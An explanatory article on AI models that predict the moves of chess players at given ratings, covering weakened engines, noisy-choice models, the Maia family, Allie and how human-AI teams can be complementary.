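# Modelling human skill levels to make AI a legible and complementary partner

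## What does it mean for an AI to model human skill?

Most game-playing AI is built to find the best move. A smaller line of research trains systems to predict what a person of a given ability will do, including their mistakes, and uses those predictions to build AI that people can follow, learn from or work beside. Chess is the main testing ground because programs have outplayed the best humans since about 2005, regular players have numerical ratings, and websites store the moves of billions of games.

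Suppose a club player reviews a lost game with an engine, a program that plays chess, usually as strongly as possible. The engine recommends sacrificing a knight. The following week, the player reaches a similar position and makes the sacrifice, and the opponent replies sensibly. The sacrifice now works only if the player finds a quiet rook move. The player doesn't see it, and a few moves later is a knight down with nothing gained in return. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, describe a familiar pattern in which people adopt engine moves and then cannot follow them up.

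The engine made no error. Its verdict on the sacrifice assumed that an engine would play the rest of the game. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, gives a simple formula for what happens when a person plays it. The chance of carrying out a whole line is the product of the chances of finding each move in it, and the chance of finding one move depends on how far it stands above the runner-up:

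$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}, \qquad P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here Δ is the gap between the best and second-best moves in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn, the engine's unit of advantage), and Δ₀ is the smallest gap the player can detect. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. In a line of four choices, each with a gap of half a pawn, the expert finds each move with probability 0.993 and the whole line 97% of the time, while the beginner finds each with probability 0.62 and the whole line about 15% of the time. The formula is crude, since it looks at only two moves per position and treats a nearly equal second choice as a failure, but it shows how advice that is good for an expert can be bad for a beginner. Suppose the sacrifice wins 75% of games with the right follow-up and 30% without it, while a modest alternative wins 60% and needs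 little calculation. The sacrifice then wins about 74% of games for the expert but only about 37% for the beginner, who would do much better with the modest move.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) distinguishes two questions, "What move should be played?" and "What move will a human at this skill level play?" The answer to the first depends only on the position, while the answer to the second also depends on the skill level and is a set of probabilities, because people of equal strength choose differently. A human-move predictor is a model that learns from human games to answer the second question. The paper requires such a model to match human play decision by decision, because a program could win exactly as often as a club player without making any of the club player's mistakes.

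### Engines, networks and what they learn from

A chess position is the arrangement of the pieces, plus whose turn it is and a few details such as the right to castle. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classical engine as a combination of two functions. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each position the search reaches. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best option at every turn. Stockfish, the best-known engine of this type, for years evaluated positions with a weighted sum of human-designed features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Newer versions use a small neural network instead.

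DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the designed features altogether. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use a single neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which takes in a position *s* and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The first output, **p**, assigns a probability to every possible move. A network that does this is called a policy network. The second output, *v*, is the value estimate, which is the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

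AlphaZero refines the policy's initial move probabilities with tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, at each step favouring moves that have a high probability under the policy, have led to good values so far, and have seldom been visited. The final visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, π, which is normally better than the policy's. Because the network guides the search towards promising lines, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

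In self-play, the program produces its own training material by playing both sides. It starts from random parameters and, after each batch of games, adjusts them to shrink the quantity

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where *z* is the actual result (a further term keeps the parameters small). The first part pulls the value estimate towards what happened in the game. The second pulls the first impression towards the conclusion of the search, so the next search starts from a better place. No human game enters the process at any point.

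Imitation can use the same network with different training examples. The policy's target is now the move that a person played, and training raises the probability of that move. If a thousand club players fell for the same trap, the move that falls for it counts as correct. The model has to generalise from similar positions rather than rely on memory. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* puts the number of possible positions after four moves by each side in the hundreds of billions, and most positions from real games occur only once. The model also cannot predict every move correctly, because the same person may choose differently when the same position comes up again. The best-known models of this kind are the Maia family, whose current version can target any rating from 600 to 2600 on the website Lichess, according to Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*.

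### Measuring players and moves

Those ratings descend from a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised around 1960. An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength, and only differences between ratings matter. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. With a 200-point advantage, the exponent is −0.5 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same result, with 0.76 for the stronger player and 0.24 for the weaker. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). With K at 20, FIDE's usual figure for established adult players below 2400, the weaker player in this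 example would gain about 15 points for a win, and the stronger player about 5.

Elo's system treats every rating as equally precise, and *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) identifies this as its basic weakness. Glicko-2 attaches an uncertainty to each rating and changes the rating faster when results stop fitting it. Lichess, whose public game records supply much of the data for this research, uses Glicko-2. New players there start at 1500, and a forum answer in Lichess' *How does Glicko-2 rating works?* gives the starting uncertainty as plus or minus 1000, meaning that a new player's strength is 95% likely to be between 500 and 2500. When researchers sort games by rating to train a model, some of the "1500 players" may therefore be newcomers of quite different strength. A 1500 rating on Lichess also isn't equivalent to 1500 elsewhere, because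 ratings compare players only within one pool, according to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*.

A rating sums up many games. For a single decision, researchers use win-probability loss, which is how far a move lowers the mover's chance of winning, as judged by a strong engine. The engine's centipawn score *c* first needs converting into a probability. Lichess uses a curve that simplifies to

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

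and takes games among players with ratings of 2300 as its benchmark. Giving away 300 centipawns in a level position cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 25%. Giving away the same 300 when ten pawns ahead cuts it from 97.5% to 93%, which hardly matters. In principle no move can raise the figure, because the evaluation of a position already assumes the best reply to it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who convert scores with winning rates from their own data, call a loss of 10 percentage points or more a blunder.

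Win-probability loss does not account for how difficult a move is to find. Two players may each lose 15 points, one by overlooking a simple capture and the other by missing a defence that few masters would find. Lichess points out that Stockfish can assess whether a move is sound but not how hard it is to find. A human-move predictor can estimate this difficulty because it gives the probability that a player at each level will choose the sound move.

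### Why chess, and what it leaves out

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because it meets three requirements. AI must be superhuman at the task, so that its own limits do not prevent it from matching any human level. Many human decisions must be recorded, each with its context. The people who made them must range widely in skill. People played over a billion chess games online in 2019 alone, and the records include the positions they faced, the moves they chose and the time they took. When the two wrote, the mean rating on Lichess was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

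Chess is unusually convenient for modelling human skill because its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in an undisputed result. A doctor, by contrast, works with partial information about a patient, sometimes learns the right diagnosis late or never, and has no rating that measures skill. Even the diagnosis treated as correct may be the judgment of a panel of experts. Win-probability loss depends on a machine far stronger than the people it evaluates. Without one, researchers cannot easily tell a human error from a human insight that the machine lacks. Findings from chess are therefore best read as evidence of what is possible under favourable conditions. Whether they carry over to medicine, law or lending, fields that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also have in mind, needs to be tested separately.

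### Legible and complementary

Researchers hope that AI that takes account of human skill will help people oversee strong systems, learn from them, and make better decisions while using them. People who can follow what a strong system does have some chance of noticing when it goes wrong. If they have learned from it, they should also play better afterwards without the machine. Success at one of these goals does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a player who copies every engine move will decide very well but may learn nothing, and an inspector can catch an AI's bad decisions without getting better at the task.

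Oversight and learning both depend on legibility. Actions or reasoning are legible if a less skilled person or model can follow, check or continue them. Hamade and colleagues use the last of these as their test, counting an action as interpretable if and only if a weaker agent can find an effective way to follow it up. This test needs no explanation in words, which is useful because some chess moves may have no short explanation. (Complexity theorists believe that evaluating general game trees lies outside the class NP, which roughly means that a correct verdict need not come with a short proof that anyone could check quickly.) But continuing is easier than checking. A player may handle the position after a move well and have no idea whether the move was good, which would be little use to an overseer. Legibility also depends on the person, so the four-move line from earlier is legible to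 the expert but mostly illegible to the beginner.

There are two standards for judging decisions that a person and an AI make together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines human augmentation as a person with an AI doing better than the person alone. Complementarity, which the paper calls synergy, requires the pair to do better than either alone. Suppose a person gets 70 cases in 100 right and an AI gets 80. A team score of 76 is augmentation, though the AI alone would have done better. Only a score above 80 is complementarity. On average, experiments find augmentation but not complementarity, according to both that paper and a larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

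Legibility and complementarity conflict because an AI that thinks as the person does is easy to follow but tends to fail on the same cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows that complementarity depends on each side's ability to correct the other's errors, which requires errors that fall on different cases. Take the error rates above, 30% for the person and 20% for the AI, and assume yes-or-no questions and a team that keeps any answer on which both members agree, so that it fails whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 6% of cases and the team could in theory reach 94%. If the AI errs only where the person also errs, the ceiling is 80%, the AI's own score, and complementarity is impossible however well the two cooperate. A perfect predictor of one person's choices is the extreme case,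 since as an adviser it could only recommend what that person was going to do anyway. Errors can also overlap without deliberate imitation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions.

But an AI that merely makes different mistakes from the person does not help much either. The 94% is a ceiling, and the pair reaches it only if someone recognises which of them is right every time they disagree. A person who cannot make sense of the AI's answer has to accept it on trust or overrule it on instinct. So the person needs a partner that makes different mistakes and whose answers they can understand.

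An AI can sometimes be both strong and legible, because it need not resemble the person in every respect. It can judge positions far better than the person does and then choose, from several good moves, one whose consequences the person can handle. This requires a strong evaluation and a prediction of what the person will do next. If the only good move is as hard to follow up as the knight sacrifice, the AI has to give up some strength or some legibility.

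## Why does a weakened engine not play like a weak person?

One way to imitate a 1500-rated player is to weaken an engine until it plays at that level. Programmers have long done this to give people opponents they can beat, usually by one of three methods.

The most common way to weaken an engine is to limit how deep it searches. Depth counts half-moves (a move by one side), so at depth 1 the engine looks only at its own next move. The limit is approximate. According to the official Stockfish FAQ, at high depths Stockfish discards over 90% of the possible moves, and it follows important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth.

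Another way to weaken an engine is to add random errors. Stockfish has skill levels from 0 to 20. It searches the same way at every level but sometimes plays a worse move from its list of candidates, more often at lower levels. At level 0, it may find a deep combination and then play something else. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives rough ratings of 1320 for level 0 and 2204 for level 5. Setting a target Elo rating also adds randomness to Stockfish's choice of moves, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026).

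Engines that learn by self-play offer a third option, which is to use a copy saved early in training (a checkpoint). Early checkpoints of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, are weak players.

Any of these methods can lower an engine's results to a club player's level, but until 2020 there was little evidence beyond players' impressions of whether its moves also resembled a club player's.

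### The 2020 tests

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested depth limits and early checkpoints on real games from Lichess. They built nine test sets of 10,000 games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They dropped the first ten half-moves of every game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per band. They scored the engines by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the engine chose the person's move.

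| Engine version | Band it matched best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, version 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, version 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |

The fifteen depth-limited versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched more moves the stronger the players were, and at depth 15 the gap between the 1900 and 1100 rating bands was 5 percentage points. If limiting depth made an engine play like a weak person, the shallow versions would have matched weak players best. The strongest version available is therefore the best Stockfish for predicting even a fairly weak player. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as depth decreased, since depth 1 did better than depth 5.

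The paper also found that Stockfish at depth 5 and at depth 15 chose the same move in only 47% of positions. Lowering the depth limit therefore changed more than half of the engine's moves, but the new moves were no closer to those of weak players.

Leela did better, matching up to 46% of human moves, but each version's accuracy hardly depended on the players' ratings. The weakest versions matched weak players slightly better, and the strongest matched strong players slightly better. Version 2700 (a number on Leela's own internal scale) matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. An early checkpoint is a kind of beginner, but it has only played against itself, so there is no reason to expect its gaps in knowledge to be the same as a human beginner's.

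The 2020 paper did not test random errors. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) later reported that Stockfish, limited to the player's own rating, chose the same move as people 24–40% of the time, while the Maia models had passed 50% in 2020.

So a person and a program can get equal results while making different decisions. A person rated 1200 may lose by overlooking knight forks, while a program with the same rating may play twenty excellent moves and then give away a rook. The research team's summary on a University of Toronto website describes the depth-limited engine as regular Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

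### Error as noise

Noise is also a standard account of human error in economics and AI. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought it into game theory under the name quantal response. AI researchers more often speak of softmax choice or Boltzmann rationality. If move *i* has value *v*ᵢ, the player chooses it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda v_j}}$$

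The number λ sets the amount of noise. At λ = 0 every move is equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best move. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions the ability to cover this range with a single parameter as one of the model's attractions. Lowering λ models a weaker player.

Take a hypothetical position with three moves. The best wins 60% of the time, a sound alternative wins 55%, and a capture that looks like a free piece but walks into a trap wins 20%. With λ = 5, the model gives the best move a probability of 52%, the alternative 41% and the capture 7%. Now suppose that half of all beginners grab the piece. Lowering λ makes the capture more likely, but it can never overtake the alternative, because

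$$\frac{P(\text{capture})}{P(\text{alternative})} = e^{\lambda(0.20-0.55)} = e^{-0.35\lambda}$$

and this is below 1 for every positive λ. The two are level only at λ = 0, where the player picks at random and each move gets a third.

The model can't reproduce the beginners' average result here either. If half of them take the piece and the rest split evenly between the other two moves, their average chance of winning is 39%, compared with 45% for a player choosing at random. Adding noise can't make a player do worse than chance, as a trap can. To match the beginners' overall results, a noisy player has to make up the difference in other positions, with mistakes the beginners would not make.

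The usual model assumes that players misjudge the value of each move by a random amount, and that these errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every move. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, show that without the assumption about independence and distribution, a model can have people choose a worse option more often than a better one. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 2, and a person overrates the first by 2 nine times in ten. They will choose the worse option those nine times, even if a large underestimate on the tenth brings the average error to zero. But a model this flexible can fit any behaviour after the fact, so it predicts nothing. It becomes useful only when there is evidence other than the choices themselves about which moves people overrate.

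### What human errors depend on

Before the Maia work, researchers had already fitted noise models to chess on a large scale. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, wanted to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. They had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate the available moves in tournament games and gave each move a weight

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

where δᵢ is how much worse the move is than the best one, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is already ahead. A further formula turns the weights into probabilities. The parameter *s*, sensitivity, reflects how well a player tells slightly inferior moves from good ones, and *c*, consistency, how reliably the player avoids poor ones.

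The fit was good. As ratings rose from 1600 to 2700, *s* fell from 0.168 to 0.080. The model predicted that 1600-rated players would choose the engine's first move 44.0% of the time, and they did so 42.9% of the time. For 2700-rated players, it predicted 56.2% and the actual rate was 56.3%. Strong players choose an engine's preferred move more often, which may explain why every version of Stockfish matched them best. But Regan and Haworth's formula gives a worse move a lower probability for every player, so, like softmax, it can't make the tempting capture more likely than a better move. They note that they had essentially fitted only averages, and a model can get the average error right while predicting errors on the wrong moves.

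In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) asked what makes an error likely. They used positions with at most six pieces, for which tablebases (complete solutions worked out backwards from the end of the game) give the true result under perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They measured the danger of a position by its blunder potential, β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs, mostly in very fast games, and 880,000 by top tournament players.

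The position affected whether players blundered more than their skill did. Among the amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in β raised the blunder rate by more than a drop of 600 rating points did. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders. Features of the position alone gave 75% accuracy, the players' ratings alone 55% and the time remaining 53%. Adding ratings and time to the position features did not improve accuracy. Skill still counts, because when the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

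A simple noise formula describes the average pattern well. If a player is *k* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

$$\frac{\beta}{k - (k-1)\beta}$$

The best fit was *k* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *k* ≈ 100 for the top players. On these curves, an amateur blunders 2.8% of the time when β is 0.3, and a top player blunders 8.3% of the time when β is 0.9. The crudest kind of weakened engine plays a random legal move on a fixed share of its turns, so it would blunder three times as often at β = 0.9 as at β = 0.3. The amateurs' fitted rate rises more than thirteenfold over the same range, so their errors are much more concentrated in dangerous positions than the engine's.

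Some positions don't fit any formula of this kind. Among the most common positions, Anderson and colleagues found several in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In a noise model, less noise means fewer blunders in every one of these positions. The examples in their paper were all forced wins in which the player could do no worse than draw, so deliberate gambling can't explain the blunders. Perhaps the stronger players shared a wrong idea that hadn't occurred to the weaker ones.

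The way an engine's evaluation of a move changes as it searches deeper gives some indication of which wrong moves tempt people. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) describes research by Regan and Tamal Biswas that tracks these changes. In the 2008 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik captured a pawn with a knight against Viswanathan Anand. Stockfish rated the capture well at depths 9 to 14 and found the refutation only at depth 15. Over a million analysed moves, the depth needed to expose a player's mistakes rose steadily with rating, from almost zero for novices to a little over 10 for the best. A capture like Kramnik's tempts players who stop calculating while it still looks good.

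Limiting an engine's depth fails to reproduce human mistakes. Regan's explanation is that how deeply a person thinks depends mainly on the position, since people stop when they are satisfied with what they have found. A fixed limit instead stops every search at the same nominal depth. Regan had earlier tried giving each player a habitual depth, but could not get the model to fit.

The engine's values may also be slightly wrong for human players. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish evaluates as level and that Lichess players reached 16 million times in one month. Park found that, after adjusting for ratings, some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about two percentage points. The pattern largely held in a separate group of accounts. The side that did worse also took longer over its moves, which suggests that its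 decisions were harder. Another possible explanation is that the players who choose an opening know it unusually well, and Park's data can't separate the two.

Human error does contain some noise. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the latest Maia model, finds that accuracy in predicting low-rated players' moves levels off at around 50% because their play is "inconsistent and stochastic".

### The case for noisy-choice models

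Noisy-choice models have the advantage of needing very little data. Regan and Haworth fitted two parameters per rating level, using about 5,000 to 25,000 positions for each level, whereas models that imitate human moves learn from millions of games. Many settings have no such record. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that if a system knows what people want, it can predict their behaviour in an environment where nobody has yet observed them by assuming that they pursue their goals with some error. An imitation model trained in one environment may not transfer to another.

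The weakness, they argue, is errors that repeat. Suppose someone walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. The usual model still expects the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as a fresh draw. (Regan and Haworth also treat moves as independent.) In some environments this made the model no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the noise once, to a person's whole way of behaving, or policy π:

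$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here *J*(π) is the average reward the policy earns, and β has the same role as λ did earlier. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but people keep their bad habits, so each action the system observes improves its next prediction. In a cooperative cooking game, this method predicted people about as well as imitation did, with far less data. It still assumes that people are close to optimal, which was roughly true in that game but isn't true of a beginner at chess.

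## How do models learn to predict moves at a given rating?

Models can learn human errors from recorded games instead of assuming how people err, as noise models do. Go researchers trained networks on human games before AlphaZero made self-play the usual method. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on professional games. It predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as often as a strong amateur does, and without any search it beat GnuGo, a conventional Go program, in 97% of games. This network only had to predict experts, but a model of players at every level must also account for skill. The three generations of Maia each do this differently.

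### Nine networks

The first Maia uses a separate network for each rating band. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into the nine bands they used in their engine tests (1100 to 1900), kept only games between players in the same band, and trained one network on 12 million games from each. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength on the same number of self-play games.

Each network is a small version of AlphaZero's. Its input is a stack of 8×8 grids that mark where each type of piece stands. Convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring squares, turn these grids into AlphaZero's two outputs, the move probabilities and the value estimate. If a person in position *s* played move *a*, training reduces

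$$-\log p(a \mid s)$$

which is 0.69 when the network gave that move a probability of 50%, and 2.30 when it gave it 10%. Over many games, the total is lowest when the probabilities match how often people at that level choose each move. A much larger network was only slightly more accurate.

The input also includes the previous 12 half-moves, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. People follow plans, so their earlier moves help predict the next one. For example, a player who has just lined up two pieces against a pawn will probably take it. Past moves are of little use to an engine, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position.

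Maia predicts moves without searching through possible continuations. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a tree search of only ten simulated continuations per move, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points, and longer searches made no further difference. Search favours moves that work out well, while the policy network's initial choice is closer to what a club player does. The Maia Chess instructions are therefore to limit the networks to one position per move, which turns search off.

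Each network was most accurate near the rating it had trained on, and its accuracy fell as the players' ratings moved further from that level. Accuracy peaked at 50.8% for the 1100 network and 52.9% for the 1900 network. No depth-limited Stockfish or version of Leela had shown this pattern. The lowest accuracy of any Maia network within these bands was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This equalled the best result of any engine in the same tests. Most networks peaked one band above their own, probably because stronger players make more good moves and good moves are easier to predict.

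The 1100 and 1900 networks still chose the same move in 65% of positions, despite the 800-point difference in rating.

Maia was also better than Leela at predicting large mistakes, but its top choice is a poor guide to how often people make them. Suppose 60% of players make a necessary recapture and the other 40% are split evenly among four different mistakes. A program that always plays the most popular move would recapture every time, even though 40% of players go wrong. Maia Chess gives this as the reason the networks play better than the people they learned from.

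### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict only whether the next move would be a blunder, meaning a move that lowers the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points. The training set contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves from games for which Lichess already had Stockfish evaluations. Half the moves in the test set were blunders, so random guessing would score 50%.

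The network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the time remaining and the engine's score for the position. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, was right 56.4% and 63.0% of the time, respectively, with the same inputs. The researchers also tried using Maia's move predictions for this task, but the specialised network did far better.

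In the endgame study by Anderson and colleagues, ratings and time added no information beyond the position itself. Here, by contrast, the extra information added 4 points, but it included the engine's score, so the gain may not have come from the ratings or time.

With 71.7% accuracy on a balanced test, the network would raise many false alarms in real games. If one move in ten is a blunder, and the network is right 71.7% of the time on both blunders and other moves, then in 1,000 positions it would flag about 72 of the 100 blunders, but also about 255 of the 900 other moves. This means only 22% of its warnings would precede a blunder.

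Groups are easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, a larger version of the network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of players had blundered. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping decisions reduces noise. These predictions could help a teacher choose practice positions, even if they can't be used to predict what a particular student will do.

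### One network for every rating

Because the nine networks are trained separately, the 1300 and 1500 networks may predict different moves either because players change as they improve or only because the two training runs turned out differently. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes positions where the original networks predict that players will move correctly at one level, blunder at the next, and move correctly again at the one after that. A teaching tool that relied on these predictions might tell a 1300-rated player to make a change that players don't actually make as they improve.

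Maia-2 is a single network that takes ratings as input. It learns an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each 100-point rating band from 1000 to 2000, plus one for everyone below and one for everyone above. Each prediction uses the embeddings for the player's and the opponent's ratings.

Convolutional layers first turn the position into a set of feature maps, which are 8×8 grids that each respond to some learned pattern. This stage doesn't depend on the ratings. Attention layers then combine the maps. Each map has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and the better one map's query matches another's key, the more information flows from the second to the first. Skill enters through the queries:

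$$Q^* = Q + (e_{\text{player}} \oplus e_{\text{opponent}})\,W$$

Here ⊕ joins the two embeddings end to end and *W* is a learned matrix. Changing a rating changes every query, and therefore which features of the position count most towards the predicted move. All levels share the same parameters, so what the network learns from 1300-rated players also shapes its predictions for 1500-rated players.

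Tang and colleagues tested how coherent the predictions were on 100,000 positions. They called the treatment of a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating. This standard is strict, since a single tiny dip fails it. The original networks met it in 1% of positions and Maia-2 in 27%. They also counted positions in which the model predicted a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. These made up about 17% of positions for the original networks and about 22% for Maia-2.

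Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%. The original Maia networks for ratings 1100 and 1900 disagreed in 35% of positions. The two studies used different positions, but the comparison suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from chance differences in training.

Anderson and colleagues had found common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A model forced to predict steady improvement as ratings rise would get these positions wrong. Tang and colleagues chose a design that encourages smooth predictions across ratings but doesn't require them.

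Maia-2 was 0.8 points more accurate than the original Maia networks when each of three groups of players was matched with the best of the three Maia networks in the comparison. Maia-2 averaged 53.25% over the groups, and the matched networks averaged 52.4%. Maia-2's lead over the best single Maia network was nearly 2 points, but that comparison uses one network for all three groups, and each original network was meant for a particular level.

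Maia-2 improved more clearly in the probabilities it gave to moves. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the moves people actually played, fell from 4.67, the best figure for an original network, to 4.07. The typical probability of the move played therefore rose from about 21% to 25%. Tang and colleagues achieved this without using recent moves as input, which made training more efficient and lets the model handle puzzles and other positions with no game history.

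### Squares as tokens

*Chessformer*, the May 2026 paper on Maia-3, replaces the convolutional layers with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer processes its input as a set of units called tokens and uses attention to pass information between them. In Maia-3, each of the 64 squares is a token. Each token contains 12 numbers showing which piece, if any, is on the square, and another 12 for each of the seven previous positions. It also includes a 128-number embedding of each player's rating, for a total of 352 numbers per token.

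Attention has no built-in sense of where tokens are, so designers have to add it. In text, the distance between words is usually a good guide to how closely they are related. Distance works badly in chess, where two opposite corners are as far apart as squares can be and yet lie on the same diagonal. That connection matters if a bishop stands on the diagonal and may not matter at all otherwise. *Chessformer* therefore adds a term *B* to the usual attention formula:

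$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V$$

The matrix *QK*ᵀ scores how well each square's query matches each other square's key, *d* is the length of each query and key, and *V* holds the information that passes between squares. *B* adds a number for every pair of squares. The network calculates *B* for each position by compressing the whole board into a short summary and using that to mix a set of learned templates. In one example with a white rook on c1, *B* is higher for squares a rook's move away, and *QK*ᵀ is higher for important pieces. Together they give a high score to a pinned black knight on c5. In a small version of Maia-3, this method was 0.7 points more accurate than the better of two simpler methods.

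Ratings enter along a continuous scale. The network learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and blends them for any rating *k*:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500/5000, or 0.7, so the embedding is 70% weak and 30% strong. At 1600 it is 68% weak and 32% strong. The method comes from *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), which used it in a model called Allie with end points of 500 and 3000.

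Maia-2's bands treat players rated 1301 and 1399 as identical but those rated 1399 and 1401 as different. Blending avoids this, and it lets the network use what it learned about nearby ratings when a rating has few games. Only the input changes in proportion to rating. The later layers can still turn a small change in rating into a large change in the predicted move, or into none. Blending can therefore model behaviour that doesn't change in proportion to rating, which was Tang and colleagues' reason for choosing bands.

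### Comparing the models

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare, because endings are easier to predict than openings and strong players are easier to predict than beginners. Zhang and colleagues built a test set that later researchers have reused. It contains 884,049 positions from blitz games (usually three to five minutes per player) on Lichess in 2022, drawn from a sample that had roughly equal numbers of games at each rating level. Like the 2020 test sets, it leaves out the first ten half-moves and moves made in a hurry. *Chessformer* reports these results, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points:

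| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million across nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

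Model size explains little of this ranking, since the smallest Maia-3 nearly matched Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters. Including recent moves in the input explains more. Without them, the small Maia-3 scored 54.0% instead of 55.4%, which accounts for 1.4 of the 3.4 points between it and Maia-2. The remaining 2 points come from the design and the training data. The test also put Maia-2 at some disadvantage because it had trained only on rapid games, which are slower.

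Allie and GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, are given the record of the game, not the board. Allie treats each move as a word and predicts the next one. To do this well, it has to work out where the pieces are from the moves. Zhang and colleagues found that its top choice was legal in practically every position from human games. When the king was in check in randomly generated games, its top choice was still legal 96.6% of the time.

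Much simpler models of move sequences don't manage this. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) built a model for each of seven skill groups by counting which moves tend to follow short runs of earlier moves. The models use only the previous four half-moves and don't represent the board, so they can suggest illegal moves. They correctly identified a game's skill group from its moves 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The paper reports improvements of up to 39.1% over a benchmark built from the same seven models, so the figure doesn't show how they would compare with Maia.

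A more recent paper, *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026), has a similar problem. Published in August, it claims state-of-the-art accuracy of 55.23% for a model with 15.3 million parameters, tested on 1.1 million positions from rapid games played in February 2025, with openings included. The only outside result it compares against is Maia-2's published score of 53.25%, which comes from games played in 2019. It does not compare its model with Allie or Maia-3, although *Chessformer* had reported 57.1% three months earlier.

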